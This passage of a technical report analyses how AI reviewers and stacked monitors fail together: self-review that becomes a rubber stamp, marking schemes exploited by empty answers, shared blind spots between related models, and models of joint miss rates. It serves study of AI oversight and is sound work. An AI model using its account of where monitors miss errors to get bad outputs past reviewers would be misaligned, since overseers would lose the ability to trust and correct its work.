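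The differences between policies may be partly chance, because each result came from a single training run. When Song and colleagues reversed 5% of an external check's decisions, Qwen2.5-Coder kept only 4% of its starting score on HumanEval, compared with 23% when the check was intact and 26% when they reversed 20% of its decisions. A check with more errors is unlikely to be better, so random variation probably explains part of the result. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 90 studies of self-improving AI and found that only 22% independently tested the results of two or more complete reruns.

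### Rising acceptance and falling correctness

Song and colleagues report that self-review can become a rubber stamp, with the reviewer's scores rising as the programs get worse. They call the model's own verdict the clearest case but do not tabulate those scores, and the policy always accepted exactly a quarter of the programs.

The pattern is more directly visible in the published figures for SantaCoder's predictability check. Its pass rate rose from 16.7% in the first round to 23.5% in the fifth, while the model's MBPP+ score fell from 14.3% to 3.2%. But the pass rate is hard to interpret because the check was designed to keep a fixed quarter of the programs. The other models' results were less consistent. Qwen2.5-Coder's pass rate rose from 17.6% to 23.6%, but its MBPP+ score also rose over the same rounds, from 4.5% to 10.0%, while its HumanEval+ score halved.

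Chen and colleagues describe another experiment that lends some support. A model's own judge accepted more and more of the model's answers, but accuracy on a hidden test did not change. A developer who watched only the acceptance rate would have thought the model was improving.

### Why self-review can amount to no review

Song and colleagues also prove that self-review has no effect under one condition. Let p(c) be the probability that the model writes program *c* for a given task, and r(c) the probability that the reviewer accepts it. The share of *c* in the accepted training data is

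p(c) × r(c) / Z

where *Z* is the overall acceptance rate for that task. If the reviewer is equally likely to accept every program that the model might write, then r(c) always equals *Z*. The two cancel, leaving p(c), so the accepted programs have the same mixture as the unreviewed ones and the model learns what it would have learned without a reviewer.

Suppose 40% of a model's programs are correct. A reviewer that accepts 90% of the correct programs and 20% of the incorrect ones produces training data that is 75% correct. A reviewer that accepts the same share of both leaves the figure at 40%, whether that share is 90% or 10%, so being stricter does not help if the reviewer cannot distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones.

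The proof assumes that a self-reviewing model will reach this condition, and the experiment only partly supports that assumption. After five rounds, 32.0% of the programs that Qwen2.5-Coder accepted in its own review ran successfully, compared with 33.4% of the programs from the model trained without review. By that measure, the review had stopped working, but the self-reviewing model still scored 12% on HumanEval+, compared with 4% for the model trained without review.

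Self-review can be worse than no review. If the reviewer in the example accepted 90% of the faulty programs but only 50% of the correct ones, 27% of the training data would be correct. This could happen if the reviewer favored familiar code and the model's most familiar coding patterns were wrong.

A second theorem gives a condition under which AI review remains close to a trusted external review. Suppose that the two reviewers' acceptance probabilities never differ by more than ε for any program, and that the external reviewer would accept at least a share z₀ of the model's output. The difference between the two sets of training data, added up over all programs, is then at most

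2ε / (z₀ − ε)

If ε is 0.05 and z₀ is 0.5, the bound is 0.22, so at most 11% of the training data differs. If the model deteriorates until the external reviewer would accept only 10% of its output, the bound rises to 2, which is its largest possible value and therefore guarantees nothing. The AI reviewer is as accurate as before, but its errors matter more because so few good programs remain.

A model can improve under a reviewer of its own kind if the reviewer stays fixed. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model on medical tasks that a frozen copy of the original model had written. The copy also wrote the marking scheme for each task and graded the answers. Initially, almost 99% of these schemes could be exploited by an answer that mentioned the expected topics without saying anything useful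 about them.

Before training on a task, the system therefore tested its marking scheme. The frozen copy wrote one useless answer designed to score well and one honest answer written without seeing the scheme. If the honest answer did not outscore the useless one by a clear margin, the copy revised the scheme, up to twice. On a test with marking schemes written by physicians, the trained model scored 10.3 points higher than a model trained without these improvements.

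The marking schemes also drew on passages from a medical database, so the frozen copy was not the only source of information. Freezing the copy kept its standards from drifting as the trained model changed, but could not remove any blind spots the two shared from the start.

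## Why a reviewer misses the errors it shares with the system it reviews

A reviewer can share blind spots with the system it reviews even if neither has trained the other. Some inputs are hard for almost everyone, and two models may also share a base model or have similar training data. The reviewer then tends to miss errors on the same inputs where the system makes them, so estimates based on its average miss rate make the pair look safer than it is.

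### The covariance formula

Call the system under review the producer. Let b(x) be the probability that the producer makes an error on input *x*, and t(x) the probability that the reviewer misses that error if it occurs. Suppose for now that the two failures are independent on any single input. An error then gets past the reviewer on input *x* with probability b(x) × t(x). Writing E[ ] for an average over all the inputs the system meets in use, the escape rate is

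escape rate = E[b × t] = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The last term is the **covariance** of b and t, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive if the reviewer tends to do badly on the same inputs as the producer and negative if the reviewer tends to do best where the producer does worst. Multiplying the two average rates gives the right answer only when the covariance is zero.

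Suppose a coding agent receives 8,000 easy requests and 2,000 hard ones. It gets 1% of the easy requests and 21% of the hard ones wrong, which gives 80 + 420 = 500 errors, or 5% of all requests. The table compares three reviewers. Averaged over all requests, each has a 10% chance of missing an error. If a reviewer's misses were independent of the agent's errors, we would expect 50 errors to escape.

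| Reviewer | Miss rate on easy requests | Miss rate on hard requests | Errors that escape | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struggles with the same requests as the agent | 5% | 30% | 130 | 0.008 |
| Equally good at both kinds | 10% | 10% | 50 | 0 |
| Strongest on hard requests | 12% | 2% | 18 | −0.0032 |

The 10% average weights every request equally, but most of the agent's errors come from hard requests. The reviewer in the top row therefore misses 130 of the agent's 500 errors, or 26%. If a developer tested it on errors spread evenly over all requests, it would appear to miss only 10%.

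Dividing inputs into broad categories can hide part of the covariance. Suppose hard requests come in two equally common kinds, and neither the agent nor the reviewer fails on the first kind. On the second, the agent errs 42% of the time and the reviewer in the top row misses 60% of the errors. Their average rates on hard requests are still 21% and 30%, but 252 errors escape instead of 126.

### Why separate development does not make failures independent

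Engineers first studied this problem in software written by people. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the output that most of the programs agree on. The method works best if the programs fail independently, and its supporters expected that programs written by separate teams would.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separate teams are not enough. They imagined a large population of programmers who could have written the program, and let θ(x) be the share of them whose programs would fail on input *x*. If a project picks two programmers at random and they work separately, both programs fail on *x* with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs,

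P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty differs from one input to another. It is never negative, so on average two separately written programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee proved that failures are independent only if every input that occurs in use is equally difficult.

The coding agent's error rates of 1% on easy requests and 21% on hard ones have an average of 5% and a variance of 0.0064. Two separately written programs with these rates would both fail on 0.89% of requests, about 3.6 times the 0.25% expected if their failures were independent. Three would all fail on 0.19%, about 15 times the rate expected under independence. Dividing both error rates by ten would make the programs much more reliable, but two of them would still fail together 3.6 times as often as expected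 under independence.

Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe such failures, because the chance of failing together varies with the input. Two programs might fail almost independently on most inputs but be almost certain to fail together on a few.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the model to programs developed by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the covariance between the two functions replaces the variance. If inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance can be negative, in which case the programs fail together less often than independent ones would. The third reviewer in the table has this advantage.

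*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* treats a negative covariance as unlikely in practice, but notes that the result for a single method is still the worst case. More exactly, two programs written by different methods never fail together more often than the average of two same-method pairs, one for each method, because the product of two numbers is never greater than the average of their squares. Mixing methods can still be a mistake if one method is much worse, since two programs written by the better method might then fail together less often than a mixed pair.

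### The coincident-failure ratio

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies this theory to AI models that write, protect and test software. The **coincident-failure ratio** compares the observed escape rate with the rate that independence predicts:

ρ = escape rate / (producer's error rate × reviewer's miss rate on seeded errors)

Seeded errors are ones that testers plant without using the producer. Dividing the escape rate by the producer's error rate gives the reviewer's miss rate on the producer's own errors, so ρ is also that miss rate divided by the reviewer's miss rate on seeded errors. For the reviewer that struggles with the same requests as the agent, ρ is 26%/10% = 2.6. For the other two reviewers, it is 1 and 0.36.

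The ratio depends on both the reviewer and the producer. The same reviewer could have a ratio of 2.6 with one producer and 1 with another. A reviewer's errors could also be independent of a producer's on memory bugs, while both make the same mistakes about who may access a file, so Ghanem recommends a separate ratio for each class of error. If either model changes, the ratios need to be measured again.

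A ratio above 1 does not prove that two models share a blind spot because of their origins. If the producer's errors are subtler than the seeded ones, almost any reviewer will miss more of them. For example, if a related reviewer has a ratio of 2.6 and an unrelated one 2.2 on the same errors, most of the excess probably comes from the errors themselves. Ghanem's proposed experiment would allow this comparison by pairing producers with three kinds of reviewers, namely related models, models from other companies and fixed programs.

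The reviewer's miss rate on seeded errors also limits the ratio. Since a reviewer can miss at most 100% of the producer's errors, the ratio can reach 10 if the reviewer misses 10% of seeded errors, but only 2.5 if it misses 40%. A low ratio may therefore mean that the reviewer misses many errors of both kinds.

Engineering standards use separation between organisations as a substitute for this kind of measurement. IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software and other systems, requires an independent reviewer to be separate from the developer technically, managerially and financially. Ghanem points out that two companies can meet all three conditions while using the same model, fine-tuning the same base model or training on the same public code. Their models may therefore have the same blind spots.

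Ghanem argues that a model writes flawed code because its training has made that kind of code look normal. A reviewer with similar training is then unlikely to flag it. A reviewer from another company has been through a different training procedure and may have a different base model, but the two companies' training data probably still overlap. Ghanem cites a comparison of about 331,000 C programs from nine models, in which at least 62% of the programs had vulnerabilities and the models made broadly the same kinds of mistakes.

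Ghanem presents no new experiment and calls it a hypothesis that related models fail together when they write, protect and test the same software. The available measurements mostly compare models doing the same task or judging other models' answers.

### Programs written by people and by coding agents

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another.

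Before the main experiment, each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on one million random inputs and compared its 241 outputs for each input with those of a reference program. They counted any difference as a failure.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But they failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Even if each program had failed on 1% of inputs, a higher rate than any of them had, the chance of eight independent failures on the same input anywhere in the million tested would have been only about one in 5,000. Knight and Leveson rejected the independence model at the 99% confidence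 level, according to a passage of theirs that Jack Ganssle quotes on his blog about embedded software.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed their work. In a later analysis, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) suggested that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to prevent correlated failures.

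*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the original experiment forty years later, with AI models in place of the students. The 23 models, spread across five coding-agent systems, each tried to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 screening tests, and 27 of them never failed in the main test of one million inputs.

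At least two programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if failures were independent. The ratio of observed to expected joint failures was far higher among programs written in any one language.

| Language | Programs | Expected joint failures | Observed joint failures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 18 | 23.97 | 419 | 17.5 |
| Rust | 17 | 4.91 | 419 | 85 |
| Pascal | 13 | 2.70 | 419 | 155 |
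| **All three** | **48** | **115.36** | **429** | **3.7** |

The overall ratio of 3.7 makes the programs look less alike than they were. One program failed on 10,469 inputs, so often that it would overlap with others by chance, and it accounts for roughly 85 of the 115 expected joint failures. The ratio also counts an input once whether two programs fail on it or fifteen do. Comparing the programs in pairs shows their similarity more clearly. The 21 programs with at least one failure form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. In 87 of those 121 pairs, the programs came from different agent systems.

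Most of this overlap came from one geometry mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is larger when the points form an obtuse triangle. The mistake appeared in programs in all three languages, which probably explains why each language had exactly 419 joint failures. Ron and colleagues traced some of the other failures to an ambiguity in the specification.

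Common training data may have led the models to the same shortcut, but people can make similar mistakes without it. Ron and colleagues report that geometric calculations were also the main source of joint failures among the programs students wrote for the original experiment. The repeated experiment therefore shows that different models can fail together, but not how much of the overlap comes from the models' origins and how much from the difficulty of the task.

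A single specification is also a narrow test. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered 224 programming problems with twelve models, five languages and three prompt styles. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of a problem's *T* tests, and their failures are independent, they should share F₁ × F₂/T failures on average. For example, two programs that each fail 5 of 20 tests should share 1.25 failures.

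Programs from different models failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and programs from the same model overlapped even more. Some excess overlap is likely whenever tests differ in difficulty, as Eckhardt and Lee showed, so Nogueira and colleagues analysed ordinary tests and edge cases separately. They also inspected the code and found that programs with different patterns of failure often contained the same fault. Two reviewers could therefore share a fault that a small test set does not reveal.

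Majority votes among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When the programs all came from a single model, the share was below 30%.

These experiments are most relevant to a reviewer that solves the task itself and compares its answer with the producer's. If both make the same geometric mistake, the reviewer will approve the wrong result. A reviewer that reads the producer's code or looks for counterexamples might still notice the mistake, so the overlap between two programs' errors does not directly measure a reviewer's miss rate.

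### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice questions allow comparisons of many more models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

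Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If one of three wrong answers attracted 60% of mistaken models and the other two attracted 20% each, two unrelated models that were both wrong would agree 44% of the time. Part of the observed agreement may therefore come from the questions rather than from similarities between the models.

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models from the same company also agreed about 7 percentage points more often when both were wrong, and models with the same base architecture agreed about 8 points more often. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared company and architecture. On Helm, one model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public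 connection between them. This supports Ghanem's warning about relying on company names.

A reviewer that approves any answer matching its own will approve an error whenever it makes the same one. Suppose the reviewer is wrong on half of the questions that the producer gets wrong. If the two give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, the reviewer approves 30% of the producer's errors. If they agreed on only a third of those questions, it would approve about 17%.

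Kim and colleagues used models as judges in this way and compared the results with the correct answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or model family. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge that gets a question wrong will mark the right answer as an error. A weaker model overseeing a stronger one may therefore reject good work that exceeds its own ability.

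Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a score that allows for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so a high rate of agreement is not evidence of shared errors. Their score, called CAPA, is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

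Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each picked an option according to the probabilities it assigns. Expected agreement is that chance for two independent models that give the right answer the same average probabilities as these two. Suppose there are four options and each model gives the right one an average probability of 0.8. Expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2)/3 = 0.653. If observed agreement is 0.75, the score is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.28. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum.

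Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models more similar to itself. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy of the models being judged, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% compared with 41%).

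Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. They found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. If the same holds for reviewers, a more capable reviewer may bring less improvement than its test results suggest. For instance, upgrading the reviewer might lower its miss rate on seeded errors from 10% to 6% but raise its coincident-failure ratio from 2.6 to 4.5. It would then miss 27% of the producer's errors, up from 26%.

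The cause of the trend is uncertain. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty alone probably does not explain it. Mistakes in the answer key could contribute, because when the key is wrong, two accurate models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same error. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and the trend may not have continued in newer ones.

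Some reported correlations are much weaker evidence than they appear. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Because the same outcome is subtracted from every model's forecast, the errors correlate even if the forecasts have nothing in common. If two forecasters guessed independently and at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and half the questions resolved to yes, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86, which is higher than the three models' 0.77.

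### What a training link adds

The covariance formula assumes that the two systems fail independently once the input is fixed. Eckhardt and Lee could assume this because their programmers worked separately. The assumption isn't safe when layer 2 is trained on layer 1, because the mistakes layer 2 learns depend on the mistakes layer 1 happened to make.

Imagine training the same stack many times, and let t₁(x) and t₂(x) be the shares of those runs in which layers 1 and 2 miss an error on input *x*. Their average joint miss rate is then

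E[t₁] × E[t₂] + Cov(t₁, t₂) + E[c]

where c(x) is the amount by which the share of runs in which both layers miss the error exceeds t₁(x) × t₂(x). The covariance term comes from inputs that are hard for both layers in general, and the last term comes from mistakes that pass between them in a particular training run.

The last term can be large even if every input is equally difficult. Suppose that in each training run, layer 1 learns a wrong rule that covers a random 10% of inputs. If layer 2 copies the rule exactly, t₁(x) and t₂(x) are both 10% for every input, so their covariance is zero. But the two layers miss the same errors in every run, so their joint miss rate is 10%, not the 1% it would be if they failed independently. The last term accounts for the difference of 9 percentage points.

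Most experiments on correlated errors compare models that share data, ancestry or a specification, rather than layers that are each trained on the one below. Their results include the effects of common origins and of inputs that are hard for all the models, but not the full effect of training one layer on another. A developer who applied their ratios to a layered system could therefore underestimate how often its layers fail together, or overestimate it if a later layer learns to correct the mistakes of the one below.

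Goel and colleagues provide some evidence about a single training link. They trained three larger models on labels from four smaller ones, using 15 language tasks. The larger models improved more on tasks where they had been less similar to the smaller ones before training. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy between the larger and smaller models.

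They also trained each larger model on correct labels, which identified questions that it could get right but its supervisor got wrong. When trained on the supervisor's labels instead, the larger models got 28.1% of these questions wrong. Copying may not explain all of these errors, since even a second model trained on correct labels would probably miss some of the questions that the first got right. The figure also excludes questions that the larger model got wrong with correct labels, where it might share more mistakes with its supervisor.

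We can't tell from a single link whether the overlap in errors grows or fades when a third layer learns from the second. A direct test would compare two stacks, built from the same base models, on the same bad outputs. Each layer would learn from the layer below in one stack and from its own separate set of human labels in the other. If the layers in the two stacks had similar individual miss rates, the difference between the stacks' joint miss rates would estimate how much the training links add.

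## Calculating the top-level rate when failures are correlated

Until someone runs that test, a developer has to estimate a stack's joint miss rate by calculation. In the three-layer example, where each layer misses 10% of bad outputs, the joint miss rate is 0.001 if the layers fail independently. Without any assumption about how their failures are related, it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.1 (the Fréchet bounds). The developer needs such an assumption to get a single figure, and a different assumption can change that figure more than twentyfold.

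### A fixed share of failures from a common cause

A common-cause failure is the failure of several components from one shared cause, such as a flood that disables every pump in a room. The **beta-factor model**, which engineers use for nuclear reactors and industrial safety systems, is the simplest way to allow for it. A share β of each layer's misses comes from causes that defeat every layer at once, and the rest come from causes that affect one layer at a time. If *n* layers each have miss rate *p*, then

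P(all miss) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

With β at 0.1, the common cause contributes 0.01 and three separate errors contribute 0.09³, or about 0.0007. The joint miss rate is therefore about 0.0107, almost eleven times the product.

Adding layers reduces only the second term, so it cannot bring the joint rate below 0.01. A fourth layer would lower the rate from 0.0107 to 0.0101, while halving β instead would lower it to 0.0059.

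The beta-factor model cannot represent a fault that two of the three layers share. Two refinements can, and most US reactor risk assessments use one of them. The **multiple Greek letter model** adds a parameter for each larger number of components. With three layers, β becomes the share of a layer's misses whose cause also defeats at least one other layer, and γ is the share of those whose cause defeats all three. Then

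P(all miss) ≈ βγp + 3 × (1 − β)p × β(1 − γ)p/2 + ((1 − β)p)³

The middle term covers the three ways one cause can defeat two layers while the third makes a separate error. If β is 0.1 and γ is 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.0064. If γ is 1, the formula reduces to the beta-factor model.

The **alpha-factor model** starts from a count of failure events, sorted by how many components each one affected. Suppose that 90 of 100 events affected one layer, 6 affected two and 4 affected all three. These events include 90 + 12 + 12 = 114 individual misses, of which 24 had a shared cause. Of those 24, 12 came from causes that defeated every layer. The Greek-letter parameters are therefore β = 24/114 and γ = 12/24, which give a joint miss rate of about 0.0123. Counting events suits reactors because operators keep records of past failures, and analysts can update the shares as new records arrive.

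The analyst must also decide which components belong in the same common-cause group. Guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes such a group as components with a high potential to fail from the same cause, usually because they are alike in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or surroundings. The NRC warns that uncertainties in this kind of modelling can exaggerate the risk of common-cause failure enough to affect decisions. Three overseers fine-tuned from one base model would clearly form a group. Giving the same β to a proof checker, which does not belong in that group, would overstate the stack's failure rate.

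The main weakness of all three models for AI overseers is that their inputs are hard to estimate. An engineer can take a failed pump apart to find out why it failed, but a developer who sees three layers approve the same bad output does not know whether they followed the same wrong rule or made separate errors. The models also treat separate errors as equally likely on every output, although some outputs are harder for every layer to judge.

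### A hidden score that the layers partly share

The **one-factor Gaussian model** allows for differences in difficulty. It assumes that each layer gives every bad output a hidden score for how suspicious it looks, and approves the output if the score falls below a cutoff. A layer's score is

√ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × ε

where W is the same for every layer and ε is separate for each one. Both follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The **latent correlation** ρ is the correlation between two layers' hidden scores.

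A low value of W means that the output looks innocent to every layer. Once W has a fixed value *w*, the layers fail independently, each with miss rate

q(w) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ × w) / √(1 − ρ))

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The joint miss rate is the average of q(w)ⁿ over all values of *w*.

With a 10% miss rate and a latent correlation of 0.6, each layer misses 2% of bad outputs for which W is average and 66% of those for which W is two standard deviations below average. The joint miss rate of three layers is about 0.022, which is 22 times the 0.001 expected if the layers failed independently. Layer 2 misses 39% of the bad outputs that layer 1 missed, and layer 3 misses 56% of those that both earlier layers missed.

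A latent correlation differs from the correlation between verdicts, which is only 0.32 here. The misses of the earlier reviewers A and B had a correlation of 0.33, which would correspond to a latent correlation of about 0.61.

In this model, unlike the beta-factor model, the joint miss rate of a stack in which every layer must approve falls toward zero as layers are added. Ten layers would together miss 0.4% of bad outputs. But if each layer also had a 10% false-alarm rate, and the latent correlation on good outputs were also 0.6, the ten-layer stack would reject 36% of good outputs. As more layers were added, the share of all outputs rejected would approach 100%.

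### Measurements from 28 models

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured latent correlations in 28 language models. Twenty had publicly available weights and came from ten model families, and the other eight were commercial models from different companies. Each model approved or rejected 1,557 items with known answers:

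- 400 claims, each paired with a sentence that supported or refuted it.
- 400 solutions to mathematical problems, half of them with one planted arithmetic error.
- 357 short programs, 157 of which contained an alteration that made them fail an official test.
- 400 answers to questions about common misconceptions.

Every model judged each item four times, once by giving its most likely answer and three times with some randomness, which produced 174,384 votes. Li and Hai then used how often two models approved the same items to infer the latent correlation that would produce that overlap.

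Between openly available models from different families, the average latent correlation was about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. For individual pairs, 90% of the estimates fell between about 0.24 and 0.85. In the three-layer example, correlations of 0.24 and 0.85 would give joint miss rates of 0.5% and 4.8%, so the average of about 0.6 is a poor estimate for any particular pair.

Repeated samples from one model had a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, so a majority vote among three samples was hardly better than a single vote. A stack made of one model asked three times would gain very little from its second and third layers.

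Li and Hai found that models from the same family were not clearly more alike than models from different families after accounting for ability and task. In a much larger group of models, Kim and colleagues had earlier found that shared company and architecture had a modest effect. Both results suggest measuring the overlap between two overseers directly.

To test whether the correlations were useful, Li and Hai estimated them from half of the items and predicted how committees of three to nine voters would perform on the other half. They measured a committee's loss as the share of good items it rejected plus the share of bad items it accepted, with the second share weighted by a factor between 0.25 and 4. On a scale where 1 means perfect prediction, the full model, with a separate correlation for each pair of voters, scored 0.967. A simpler model with one shared correlation scored 0.906,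 and a model that assumed independence scored 0.840.

These scores somewhat overstate how well all three models predict, because part of each score comes from predicting the differences between easy and hard tasks and between low and high weights. Within a single task and weight, the full model's score ranged from 0.66 to 0.98.

The correlations also affected how many approvals a committee should require. Simple majority voting had an average loss, multiplied by 100, of 60.25. Choosing the number of approvals to suit the costs, but assuming independence, reduced the loss to 52.50. Allowing for correlation as well reduced it to 50.77. Most of the improvement therefore came from taking the costs into account, although allowing for correlation changed the number of approvals required in 41% of cases.

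The estimates have some technical weaknesses. The averages leave out pairs in which either model approves or rejects almost everything, because the correlation for those pairs cannot be estimated reliably. About 77% of the committees' correlation tables had to be adjusted because they did not describe a mathematically possible set of scores.

The models also had to answer with a single word. When Li and Hai let eleven of the open models reason first, the models' average correlation on bad items fell in all four tasks, but the fall was clear in only two when the same pairs were compared throughout. Among the eight commercial models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the one-word correlations on bad items averaged 0.90 for checking claims and 0.78 for misconceptions, and reasoning made no clear difference. Those averages come from only three and ten pairs, respectively. If they hold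 more widely, 0.6 is too low for a stack of such models. A latent correlation of 0.8 would raise the joint miss rate in the three-layer example to 4.1%.

### The limit of majority voting

Some schemes let a majority of overseers decide, so that one false alarm cannot block a good output. If the voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, a large enough panel almost never errs. With a positive latent correlation, the error rate stops falling at

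Φ(−Φ⁻¹(a) / √ρ)

where *a* is each voter's accuracy. As the panel grows, the separate parts of the scores average out, but the shared part remains. On any output that looks innocent enough to fool more than half of all possible voters, a larger panel only becomes more certain to give the wrong answer.

When each voter is right 90% of the time and the latent correlation is 0.6, a panel of three errs 7.3% of the time, compared with 2.8% if the voters were independent. A panel of unlimited size still errs 4.9% of the time, about half as often as one voter. For voters who are right 80% of the time, Li and Hai calculate that an unlimited panel makes between 21% and 90% as many errors as a single voter across the range of correlations they measured.

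Adding models to their own committees also helped little. Going from 3 to 25 models reduced the loss from 0.245 to 0.194 on claims and from 0.527 to 0.458 on code. On mathematics, where many of the small models did little better than chance, the loss rose from 0.895 to 0.921.

Requiring more than a simple majority to approve an output reduces misses but increases false alarms. Suppose each reviewer's miss rate and false-alarm rate are both 10%, and the latent correlation is 0.6 on good and bad outputs alike. If a very large panel requires 90% approval instead of a simple majority, its miss rate falls from 4.9% to 0.35%, but the share of good outputs it rejects rises from 4.9% to 27%.

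If errors are more correlated on bad outputs than on good ones, a unanimous vote can be weaker evidence of a good output than a nearly unanimous one. In Li and Hai's example with nine voters, approval by all nine is a less reliable sign of a good output than approval by eight. Voters who judge independently would rarely all agree, even about a good output, so complete agreement suggests that they have made a shared error.

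### Shared uncertainty about the miss rates

The joint miss rate can exceed the product even if the layers fail independently. Suppose a developer tests all three layers on the same synthetic attacks and measures a miss rate of 10% for each, but does not know how closely the attacks resemble real ones. The true rate might be 1% for every layer or 19% for every layer, with equal probability. The expected joint miss rate is then

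(0.01³ + 0.19³) / 2 ≈ 0.0034

This is more than three times the product of the average rates, because the average of the cubed rates is never smaller than the cube of the average rate. If the uncertainty is symmetric, with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the expected rate for three layers is m³ + 3ms². A standard deviation of 9 percentage points gives 0.0034, while 3 points gives only 0.0013, so the correction matters mainly when test results are a poor guide to real use.

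Uncertainty about the rates raises the expected joint rate only if the layers share it. If each layer's rate could be 1% or 19% independently of the others, the expected joint rate would return to 0.001. The uncertainty is likely to be shared when all three estimates come from one test set, because a test set that is too easy makes every layer look better than it is.

The 0.0034 figure averages over two possible stacks. In one, a bad output gets past all three layers about once in a million attempts, and in the other about once in 146. Better testing could reveal which stack the developer has, but it would not remove correlated failures of the kind in the other models. Both problems can also occur together, and with the same uncertainty about the rates and a β of 0.1, the expected joint miss rate is 0.0125.

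### How the answers compare

The three corrections give joint miss rates of 0.0107, 0.022 and 0.0034. The beta-factor and Gaussian figures differ partly because a latent correlation of 0.6 links the layers much more strongly than a β of 0.1 does. The table therefore adds a Gaussian model with a latent correlation of 0.22, at which two layers miss the same outputs about as often as in the beta-factor model.

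| Model | Two layers both miss | Three layers all miss | Ten layers all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 1% | 0.10% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Shared uncertainty (1% or 19%) | 1.8% | 0.34% | 1 in 33 million |
| Gaussian, latent correlation 0.22 | 1.8% | 0.47% | 1 in 44,000 |
| Beta factor, β = 0.1 | 1.8% | 1.07% | 1 in 100 |
| Gaussian, latent correlation 0.6 | 3.9% | 2.19% | 1 in 250 |

The three models make the same predictions for two layers, but their predictions differ by a factor of three for three layers and by a factor of more than 300,000 for ten. Data on pairs of layers could not show which model is right. A developer who fits a model to a short stack and uses it to justify a longer one relies almost entirely on the model's assumptions.

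The models differ in how often a bad output defeats nearly every possible layer. In the beta-factor model, 1% of bad outputs do, however many layers there are. In the Gaussian model, such outputs exist but are rarer the more deceptive they are. In the shared-uncertainty model, no bad output has more than a 19% chance of passing each layer, so every extra layer catches at least 81% of those that remain. Layers that learn from one another could plausibly all copy the same wrong rule, so the beta-factor model's lower limit on the failure rate is more realistic for long stacks of this kind.

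### A Bayesian network for a stack

The latent correlation of 0.6 comes from models that were not trained on one another. It could therefore be too low or too high for a stack in which each layer is trained on the one below, as could the ratios from earlier experiments.

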